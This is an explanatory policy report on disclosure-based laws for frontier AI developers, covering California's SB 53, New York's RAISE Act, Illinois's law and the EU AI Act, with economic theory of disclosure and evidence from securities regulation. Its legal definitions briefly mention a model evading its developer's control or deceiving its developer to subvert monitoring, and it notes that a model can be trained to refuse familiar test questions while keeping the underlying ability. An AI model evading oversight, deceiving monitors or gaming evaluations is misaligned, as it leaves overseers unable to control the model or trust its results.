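# Disclosure Without Approval as a Regulatory Model for Frontier AI Safety Claims

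## What disclosure without approval is, and the AI laws built on it

Disclosure without approval is a form of regulation in which a company must publish specified information truthfully but does not need an authority's consent before it acts. The United States has regulated the sale of shares this way since 1933, and since the late 1980s it has required factories to report their toxic emissions to a public register. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of the same kind for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. These laws require a large developer to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, report on each new model, and tell the truth in both, after which it may release the model without approval.

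Legislators who choose this design usually want to change companies' safety conduct, meaning what they do to prevent harm, and not just what they report. A company that has to publish its test results may run better tests, or it may only write up the same tests more carefully, and readers of the report cannot always tell which has happened. Evidence is therefore needed to determine whether such rules make companies behave more safely, and most of it comes from fields older than AI.

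Every rule of this kind contains a duty to publish, which sets the subjects a company must cover and when, and a duty to be truthful. Misstatement liability enforces the duty to be truthful through legal penalties or damages for false or misleading statements, and is separate from liability for harm a product does. It normally covers only material errors, meaning those important enough that they could change a reasonable reader's judgement. A developer would make a material misstatement by reporting a clean result on a bioweapons test it never ran, but not by getting a model's release date wrong by a day. Some laws, including the AI laws, also require a company to follow its own published plan, though the company writes that plan and can usually revise it.

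To see how disclosure without approval differs from other ways of regulating a risky product, suppose a developer finds that its new model gives novices real help in growing a dangerous pathogen, and wants to release the model anyway.

- Under an approval regime, nobody may sell or use the product until an authority has judged it acceptable, so the decision belongs to an agency. American drug law works like this: a manufacturer cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has found it safe and effective.
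- Under self-certification, the government writes a standard, and the maker itself declares that its product meets the standard and answers for the declaration afterwards. The developer would compare its finding with the official limit and could not honestly certify a model that exceeded it.
- Under plain liability for harm, the developer may release the model and keep quiet. It pays damages if somebody gets hurt and can prove what caused the injury.
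- Under disclosure without approval, the developer may release the model if it publishes the finding and if its own plan does not rule the release out.

A company that honestly describes a danger does not break a rule against misstatements if the danger later causes harm, but it can break the rule by making a false statement even if nobody is hurt. Legal systems mix different regulatory designs, and a company can owe duties under several of them at once.

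### California's SB 53, step by step

The first of the American AI laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026).

The act applies to a "frontier developer", a person or company that has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most duties fall on large developers. Smaller ones must publish a short factual notice with each model (release date, languages, intended uses and the like), report certain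 incidents, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The penalties section covers only large frontier developers, so the act sets no fine for a smaller developer's false statements.

Nearly everything in the act depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. A model that gave thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, would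 fall outside the definition.

The central duty is to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework, which is a developer's plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models. California's term is "frontier AI framework". It has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
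3. applying safeguards in response to those tests;
4. reviewing tests and safeguards before deciding to release a model or to use it widely inside the company;
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and judging when a changed model needs a fresh report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
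8. detecting critical safety incidents and responding to them;
9. internal governance to make sure that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The act requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" catastrophic risk, but sets no level of acceptable risk. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion determine which risks a framework must discuss, not how much risk a model may pose. Each developer sets its own capability thresholds, chooses its own safeguards and decides whether they are good enough. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), John Bennett's analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and requires developers only to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic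 risk. The act does not prevent the release of a dangerous model if the developer's framework permits it and the developer reports its assessment honestly.

The law comes closest to regulating conduct when it requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. A developer that promises a particular test before release and then skips it has broken the law, even if it never lied about it. But the developer chooses how specific its promises are, and a vague promise leaves much less to breach. The developer can also change the framework, which it must review at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification.

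A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. A system card, the report developers already publish with a model to describe its tests, results and safeguards, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information. Because developers can publish the report on the day of release, outsiders may have no time to read it before the public starts using the model. Developers may redact the framework and the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years.

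A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it, and no transparency report would appear until release. The act therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so only the government could respond to them.

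Developers must also report each critical safety incident to a state authority. California gives them 15 days from discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The legal definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

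The act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about their implementation of, or compliance with, their own frameworks. The wording is not limited to the documents that the act requires, so the ban would seem to cover a blog post or a chief executive's interview too.

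The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot help with virology, and later learns that a faulty test hid the ability. The statement was false but lawful if the developer's staff believed the result and had run the test competently. The exception does not apply if they knew the statement was false, or if they believed it because of a test that no competent evaluator would have trusted. Cases of sincere belief in a poor test will matter a great deal, because the science of testing AI models is young and there is little settled practice for judging what was reasonable.

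A developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty. The amount depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer class and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The act gives no method for counting violations, so it is unclear whether one misleading system card would count once or many times. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, though customers, investors and injured people keep whatever rights other laws give them.

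The act protects "covered employees" who report problems, but it sets up no inspectorate to find false statements. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence them or retaliate if they tell the Attorney General, with reasonable cause, that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

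### Where SB 53 came from

SB 53 followed a more demanding bill that failed, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener, the author of both, carried in 2024. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it when considering SB 53, SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to prepare a safety protocol before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors, while a new state board issued guidance. Penalties would have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences. SB 1047 was still not an approval regime, since no official had to sign off on a release, but it set a standard of conduct that a developer could fail to meet even while being candid.

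Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it rested on too little empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. But he also wrote that safety protocols must be adopted. He then commissioned a working group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar.

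Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and emphasized independent evaluation. It drew partly on the example of the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. The group reasoned that AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about their models' risks, and that outsiders could make better policy if they had that knowledge. This argument treats disclosure as a source of information for government, so it does not depend on developers changing their behavior after they disclose.

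Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a transparency proposal in July 2025. It would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card, and made it illegal for a company to lie about its compliance with the framework. SB 53 has the same structure. Anthropic endorsed the bill, praising its use of disclosure requirements instead of "prescriptive technical mandates". It also said that without such a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

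The bill lost much of its force in its last weeks. Amendments dated September 5, 2025, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed them:

- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith;
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- moved risk assessments of internally used models out of public view;
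- narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which left outside testers without them;
- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.

The committee's analysis called the result "a much more lenient enforcement mechanism and penalty" than SB 1047's. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They also argued that a revenue threshold would miss small developers of powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek.

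The California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, although not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. If a company does the same in 2026 as it did in 2025, that is therefore not evidence that the law changed anything. The law may still matter by stopping companies from backsliding, as Anthropic predicted, but that effect is harder to observe because it would show up only as the absence of a decline. The legislature also declared that it intended to create more transparency and that collective safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care", although the act itself does not require due care.

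### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter than California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025 after negotiating changes, and she signed the amendment containing them on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) removed the bar on unreasonable risk and replaced the original text with one that follows SB 53 almost clause by clause. Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway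 and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

All three states share the definitions of catastrophic risk and of a frontier model, the ten framework matters, the ban on materially false statements and the good-faith exception. They differ mainly in deadlines, administration and penalties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
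| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year, from January 1, 2027 |
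| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, which leaves less room for generalities than California's "approaches". The New York office can also write rules, including new reporting or publication requirements, whereas California's legislature would have to amend its act to do the same. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This registration requirement differs from a licence because the statement has to identify only the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact people, and the office does not judge the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures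 Act* has a similar registration rule. It also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form and, from 2028, to undergo a yearly independent audit.

The European Union has gone further, though it too lets a company release a general-purpose model without prior approval. Providers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks their models pose. The duty to mitigate concerns a provider's conduct, and an authority can judge whether the provider has done enough. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, and require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains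 that if a provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. SB 53 provides no comparable powers. A California developer that breaks the act owes a penalty, but its model stays on the market.

The fines are also on a different scale. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. How readily the AI Office will use these powers is less certain. It has described informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice, and it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

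### Three older regimes and how to learn from them

Little is known yet about the effects of the American AI laws because they are so new. California's has been in force for less than a year, and the framework duties in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect. Three older American laws each resemble the AI laws in some respects and have decades of records.

Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 after the stock market crash of 1929. A company that wants to sell shares or bonds to the public must first file a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks, and must give investors a prospectus drawn from it. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission check whether the disclosure is complete, and they can halt an offering if the documents are misleading. They cannot halt one just because they think it is a bad investment, and sellers may not suggest that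 the Commission has endorsed its merits. Investors who bought on the strength of a materially false registration statement can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the securities. The Act is the closest to SB 53 in legal design, though the right of private investors to sue is a major difference. It addresses financial harm, and the people at risk are mostly those reading the documents.

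Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986 through the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, in response to a gas leak that had killed thousands of people at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, two years earlier. Factories that handle more than set quantities of listed chemicals must report each year how much of each they release into air, water and land, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures plant by plant. The inventory doesn't limit emissions, though other statutes do for some chemicals. It is relevant to AI because it deals with harm to neighbours who never bought anything from the factory. It also shares a weakness with the AI laws, because the factories produce the numbers themselves and may estimate where they have no measurements.

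American vehicle safety law relies instead on self-certification. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the federal government issues safety standards for features such as brakes, seat belts and crash protection, and each manufacturer certifies that its vehicles comply. No agency tests a model before it goes on sale. Federal officials test some cars bought from dealers, investigate defects, and can order recalls. The European Union uses type approval, under which an authority tests or reviews a vehicle model and approves it before sale. The two systems allow a rare comparison of self-certification and approval within one industry. The analogy to AI is looser here, because carmakers certify against government standards, while AI developers report against their own frameworks.

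Much of the best evidence on these regimes comes from natural experiments, which compare firms that a rule happened to cover with similar firms that it did not, before and after the rule took effect. For example, a disclosure law might apply only to factories with at least ten employees. If accidents fall from 10 to 7 per thousand workers in the covered factories, and from 10 to 8 in slightly smaller ones over the same years, then accidents fell by 2 even without the law. The better estimate of the law's effect is therefore a reduction of 1 per thousand workers, rather than the full 3.

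That estimate assumes that outcomes in the two groups would have changed in parallel without the law. Researchers can check whether they did so before the law, but they cannot observe what would have happened afterwards without it. The comparison is misleading if another rule takes effect for the larger factories at the same time, if owners cut staff to stay below the threshold, or if uncovered factories copy covered ones. It is weaker still when firms report the outcome themselves, because a fall in reported accidents may mean fewer accidents or less honest reporting. Separating the two requires a measurement that the firms do not control.

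## What theory predicts about disclosure duties and penalties for false statements

Economists developed the basic theory of disclosure around 1980, before most of the evidence on it existed. One early result was that a duty to publish may be unnecessary, because firms that cannot lie will often reveal what they know anyway.

### Why silence can reveal bad news

Suppose many firms sell a product whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost. Firms may stay silent but may not lie, and buyers pay one dollar for each point of quality they expect.

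If every firm stays silent, buyers expect average quality and pay $50. A firm with a quality of 80 can then gain $30 by proving its quality, and every other firm above 50 can also gain. Once those firms disclose, the silent firms range in quality from 0 to 50, so buyers pay $25 for their products. Firms between 25 and 50 then gain by disclosing, which lowers the price of the remaining silent firms' products to $12.50. After ten rounds, only firms with a quality below 0.1 are still silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

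The result does not depend on competition between firms. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a single seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. A buyer who sees an unlabelled box should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have labelled it "at least three". By the same reasoning, a label that promises at least six apples means exactly six. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but cannot misreport it. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman conceals is bad news, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

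Grossman distinguished laws against lying from laws that require particular disclosures. He argued that when proof costs nothing, a duty to disclose adds no benefit beyond a ban on lying. On that view, the valuable part of SB 53 is its ban on false statements, and developers would publish their test results without being required to. But Grossman warned readers to treat the conclusion with "extreme caution" when disclosure is costly. The California Legislature found that developers were already publishing safety frameworks, but with uneven detail, which suggests that unravelling was only partial.

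### Where the argument breaks down

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the basic unravelling result, which can fail if any of them is false. Three of them are that proof is free, that readers draw the right conclusion from silence, and that firms know their own quality. Relaxing each of these three in turn in the example above shows how much firms would still withhold.

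Suppose first that proving quality costs $10. A firm with a quality of 20 would receive $20 if it disclosed, leaving $10 after the cost. If all the firms below 20 stay silent, their average quality is 10, so a silent firm also receives $10. Unravelling therefore stops at 20, and the worst fifth of firms don't disclose. Dranove and Jin add that if cost is the only reason for silence, forcing these firms to disclose can waste more than it gains.

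If proof is free but half the buyers are inattentive and always take silence to mean average quality, unravelling stops at a quality of about 33. Attentive buyers then value a silent firm's product at about $17 and inattentive buyers at $50, for an average of about $33, so a firm with a quality of 30 does better by staying silent.

Finally, suppose that all buyers are attentive, but half the firms have never tested their products and cannot prove that they haven't. Buyers cannot tell these firms from the ones hiding bad results. The price of a silent firm's product settles at about $41, and firms that tested and found a quality below 41 stay silent too. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses this kind of silence.

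All three problems affect AI. A credible test of whether a model helps novices grow a pathogen takes expert labour, and outsiders can rarely repeat it. Few customers know which results a thorough report would contain, so they may not notice when one is missing. Developers themselves may not know how dangerous a model is, because tests can miss some of its abilities.

A further assumption is that buyers will pay for better quality. People buy AI models to write code or answer questions, and most victims of a pandemic or a large cyberattack would be people other than the buyers. If customers will not pay more for a lower risk of catastrophe, a developer gains no sales by proving that its model is safe, however carefully customers read its disclosures. It may even prefer not to raise the subject. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers. Even those with less harmful brands had reason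 to keep quiet about long-term harm, because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes.

### How publication could change conduct

The unravelling argument is about what firms reveal when their quality is fixed. Disclosure changes safety conduct only if it changes what firms gain by improving. For example, a firm could raise its quality from 40 to 60 for $15. It would lose that money if buyers could not see the difference, but if they could, the price would rise by $20 and the firm would make $5.

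Buyers are only one group whose reactions could produce such an incentive. Others might respond to a published safety framework or system card as well:

- Investors could demand a higher return from a developer that seems likely to cause an expensive accident. Their losses stop at the value of their shares, however, so they have little reason to care how much worse the accident could be.
- Neighbours of a factory can complain, sue or campaign when they learn what it emits. Everyone is a neighbour of an AI model in this sense, which gives many people a reason to object but makes it hard for them to organise.
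- Employees can compare a public promise with what they see at work, then object, resign or report a violation. Developers compete for a small pool of skilled researchers, so this pressure could be strong.
- Regulators and legislators can use the information to decide where stricter rules are needed.
- Managers may have to measure something for the first time in order to report it. A manager who learns that a plant loses a tenth of a toxic chemical through leaks may repair them to save money, even if no outsider reads the report.

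*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies, gives the fullest account of how these reactions work. It describes an "action cycle" in which readers notice and understand new information and change their choices, and companies then notice those changes and alter their practices. A policy can fail at any step. The study found that effective policies supplied facts when and where people could act on them, as part of decisions they were already making. The American government's colour-coded terrorism warnings failed this test because most people did not know what to do differently when the threat level rose.

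Fung and colleagues also found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve. The systems that improved had organised groups representing users of the information, benefited at least some of the companies that disclosed, and provided content that people could understand. AI disclosure has some organised readers among researchers, journalists and advocacy groups, but they seldom decide whether to buy a model, so they have to influence developers through publicity or politics.

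In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure routinely fails to help ordinary people with unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment. Most people don't read the documents, and many who do cannot understand or use them. One form may contain more than a reader can absorb, and it competes for attention with all the others they receive. Simplifying the form doesn't help much, in their view, because the decision itself is still complicated. Legislators keep passing disclosure laws because they look cheap and provoke less opposition than rules about conduct.

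Their criticism is strong against expecting individual users of a chatbot to study its system card, but weaker against disclosure that works through regulators, employees and managers, who have the expertise or inside knowledge that a home buyer lacks.

Measurement can also distort what managers do. Dranove and Jin report that report cards may encourage hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, because treating them lowers the published score. When a rule covers only one aspect of quality, firms may invest in that aspect and neglect the rest. An AI developer could improve its published results by training a model to refuse the questions in a familiar test, without removing the underlying ability.

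### When a false statement pays

Any benefit from publication depends on the reports being true. Economists usually analyse the temptation to lie as a comparison of expected gains and losses, an approach that Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968. A company that cares only about money will make a false statement when

G > p × F + R

where G is the gain from the statement, p is the probability that an authority detects and proves the falsehood, F is the penalty, and R is the expected loss of reputation, including lost customers and staff.

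Suppose a developer finds a worrying result shortly before release. By reporting a clean result instead, it can release the model sooner and gain $10 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If the chance of detection is one in three, the expected penalty is about $333,000, so lying is profitable unless the expected loss from reputational damage exceeds about $9.67 million. That damage occurs mainly when the lie is exposed, which happens only a third of the time, so exposure would have to cost the company about $29 million in lost business to make lying unprofitable.

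Better detection alone could not solve this problem, because a developer certain to be caught would still face only $1 million in penalties. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $30 million to deter false statements. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have allowed a penalty of 10% of a model's computing cost, or $30 million for a model that cost $300 million to train. At those same odds of detection, New York's $3 million maximum for repeat violations amounts to an expected penalty of only $1 million.

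California's maximum penalty of $1 million would barely affect a very large developer. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in under eleven minutes. Revenue is not profit, and the gain from releasing a model early comes only from additional sales. Still, the assumed gain of $10 million is less than two hours of such a company's revenue, so it is not unreasonably large.

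The one-in-three chance is only an illustration, though researchers have estimated such rates for corporate fraud. It would result, for example, if outsiders discovered half of all false statements and the Attorney General won a penalty for two thirds of those. SB 53's good-faith exception makes a penalty harder to win, while its whistleblower protections make discovery easier.

Several things could make lying less attractive than the arithmetic implies. A court might count many violations in one system card. Investors might sue under securities law, where damages can be far larger. The people who would have to sign a false report may be unwilling to lie or to risk their careers, and they may not share in the company's gain. But these deterrents are mostly separate from the penalty that legislators set. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, the California law relies heavily on reputation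 to deter false statements, and so on whether customers, employees and investors care about being misled.

### Perverse incentives for honest companies

A company can also respond to disclosure rules without lying, by arranging to have less to disclose. One way is to test less.

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) finds, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary and buyers think any seller could easily have tested, they suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so the seller tests and publishes to avoid suspicion. When the law requires sellers to publish whatever they find, a seller can stay silent without arousing suspicion, because buyers infer that it did not test.

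In the example where half the firms have tested, a silent firm receives about $41.40 under voluntary disclosure. A firm that tests can stay silent and receive the same price if the result is bad, or disclose a good result and earn more, so it expects about $58.60 on average. Testing is therefore worth about $17.20 to it. Under mandatory disclosure, buyers know that a silent firm has not tested, and they pay it $50. A firm that tests must publish every result and also receives $50 on average, so it has no reason to spend anything on testing.

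Polinsky and Shavell prove a more general version. In their model, testing is always worth less to a firm under mandatory disclosure than under voluntary disclosure, though it keeps some value because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price. They conclude that either system may be better for society, because mandatory disclosure gives buyers more of the information that firms have but leads firms to collect less of it.

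In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) found that voluntary disclosure can lead people to gather too much information, since some of it only helps one side get a better price, so less testing is not always a loss. Information about catastrophic risk is more useful than that because a developer that finds a danger can fix it. The developer might add a safeguard even if it hides the test result, but it loses that chance if it never runs the test.

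Polinsky and Shavell point out that the problem would disappear if a regulator could specify exactly which tests firms had to run. In practice, regulators know too little to do so. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. SB 53 requires even less. A developer must describe how it approaches testing and then follow that description. Developers have other reasons to test, such as finding out what their models can do, so the law is unlikely to stop them from testing altogether. It is more likely to discourage optional tests whose results could be embarrassing.

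A duty to follow a published plan also gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer wants to give outside evaluators 30 days with each new model but expects to be in a hurry for one release in five. Under a voluntary framework, it can promise the 30 days and apologise when it falls short. But if the promise is legally binding, it may instead write that it will "seek external input where appropriate", and then give evaluators less time even when it isn't in a hurry.

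Raising the penalty makes this problem worse. A $30 million penalty might deter the false statement in the earlier example, but it would also lead a cautious legal department to remove more promises. A rule that sets minimum commitments would avoid this trade-off, but legislators would have to choose those commitments. Critics might also shame a developer with a weak framework, much as buyers in the unravelling argument punish silence. AI companies have already revised some of their promises, but the revisions alone don't show whether fear of liability caused them.

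Companies can also protect themselves by writing vaguely. "We found no unacceptable biological risk" is hard to prove false, because the developer decides what is acceptable. A later test could contradict a more specific claim, such as "Novices using the model completed no more steps than novices using a search engine." The vague sentence would not reassure buyers in Grossman's model, since they assume the worst that a statement allows. It may reassure real readers, and a rule against misstatements gives the developer a reason to prefer the vague wording.

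Detail can also be lost when sellers choose their own tests. In *Test Design*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) predict that simple pass/fail tests will tend to dominate in this case, and that a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard for a pass. A system card resembles such a test if it reports only that a model stayed below the developer's own threshold.

Too much detail can be as unhelpful as too little. Grossman warned that a broad duty to disclose everything material invites lawsuits over omissions, so sellers protect themselves by publishing enormous amounts of information, some of it irrelevant. Readers then struggle to find the important facts. Milgrom analysed a buyer who can absorb only a few of the seller's data points, and found an equilibrium in which the seller presents the most favourable ones. Similarly, a developer with 40 test results, whose readers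 will look at only five, could fill its summary with the five most favourable.

### Regulating in advance or paying afterwards

Some of these problems would matter less if developers always had to pay for the harm they caused. Polinsky and Shavell show that under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same outcome. Buyers expect full compensation, so they can ignore the risk, while the firm bears the whole cost of the harm and so has a strong incentive to reduce the risk. This result holds only if the firm can pay and victims can sue.

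Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability with rules that constrain an activity before any harm occurs. He identified four considerations:

1. Companies often know more than regulators about the risks and benefits of what they do, which favours liability, because it leaves the decision about precautions to them.
2. A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, which favours regulation.
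3. A company may escape a lawsuit, for example because nobody can trace the harm to it, which also favours regulation.
4. Liability usually costs less to administer, because courts have work to do only after harm has occurred, whereas regulators must supervise everyone.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. A $100 million safeguard would remove the risk, so society would be better off if the developer bought it. But the developer can lose no more than its $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $20 million, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. If victims have only a 50% chance of proving what caused their injuries, the developer's expected loss falls to $10 million.

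A regulator that knew these figures would require the safeguard, but one that believed the risk to be 1 in 100,000 would calculate an expected harm of $10 million and wrongly conclude that the safeguard was not worth its cost. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, therefore found that neither approach is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulation can require the precautions whose value is clear, and liability can encourage others that only the company knows about.

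Disclosure without approval can help with two of Shavell's four considerations. Truthful reports give regulators some of the knowledge they lack and leave a record that victims can use to show what a developer knew. But they do not increase the developer's ability to pay. In the example above, the developer could publish the 1-in-1,000 estimate, comply with a framework that permits such a risk, and release the model without the safeguard. It would not have broken any disclosure rule, and it could still pay for only a fiftieth of the harm.

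## Evidence from before and after securities disclosure rules

Economic theory does not settle how much disclosure rules change what companies do. The longest record of evidence comes from American securities law, where Congress introduced disclosure rules in stages, in 1933, 1934 and 1964, and economists have argued about the results ever since. Most of their studies are about whether investors did better, and only a few, including one on mine accidents, are about whether companies behaved differently.

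### Disclosure or merit review

In 1933, Congress could have adopted merit review, which many states already practised. Under merit review, a state official may refuse a share offering as too risky or unfair to investors, even if the company describes it honestly. The law review article *Gotterdammerung for Securities Act* recounts that Congress chose full disclosure for the federal law but left the states' powers in place. For decades afterwards, a company could satisfy the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and still have its offering refused by a state.

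When Apple first sold shares to the public in December 1980, Massachusetts barred its residents from buying them. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report of the time, quoted in R Street's *If we had it to do over again, we would have barred Genentech*, the shares fell short of rules meant to weed out "highfliers that don't have solid earnings foundations". Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the reason as too high a price, which is much the same objection, since share prices are judged against earnings. Apple did not try to sell its shares in Illinois, where the law was also strict, according to former SEC commissioner Paul Atkins, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is a new financial product "too risky"?* (2010).

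Opponents of merit review chose this example because they already knew that Apple had become one of the most valuable companies in the world. A fair test would also count the failed companies whose shares Massachusetts kept away from its residents.

### Did investors do better after 1933?

*Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), by the economist George Stigler, was the first well-known test of the federal rules. Stigler collected large new issues of industrial shares from 1923–28, before the SEC existed, and from 1949–55, when companies had to register new issues with it. He followed each issue for up to five years and compared its price with the market average. On his scale, 100 meant that a share had kept pace with the market, so a share that rose 20% while the market rose 50% scored 80.

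The table gives his results for common shares. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average.

| Years after issue | Average score, 1923–28 issues | Average score, 1949–55 issues | Standard deviation, 1923–28 | Standard deviation, 1949–55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 43.7 | 23.9 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 27.7 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 | 43.7 | 31.0 |
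| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 30.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 | 65.1 | 38.9 |

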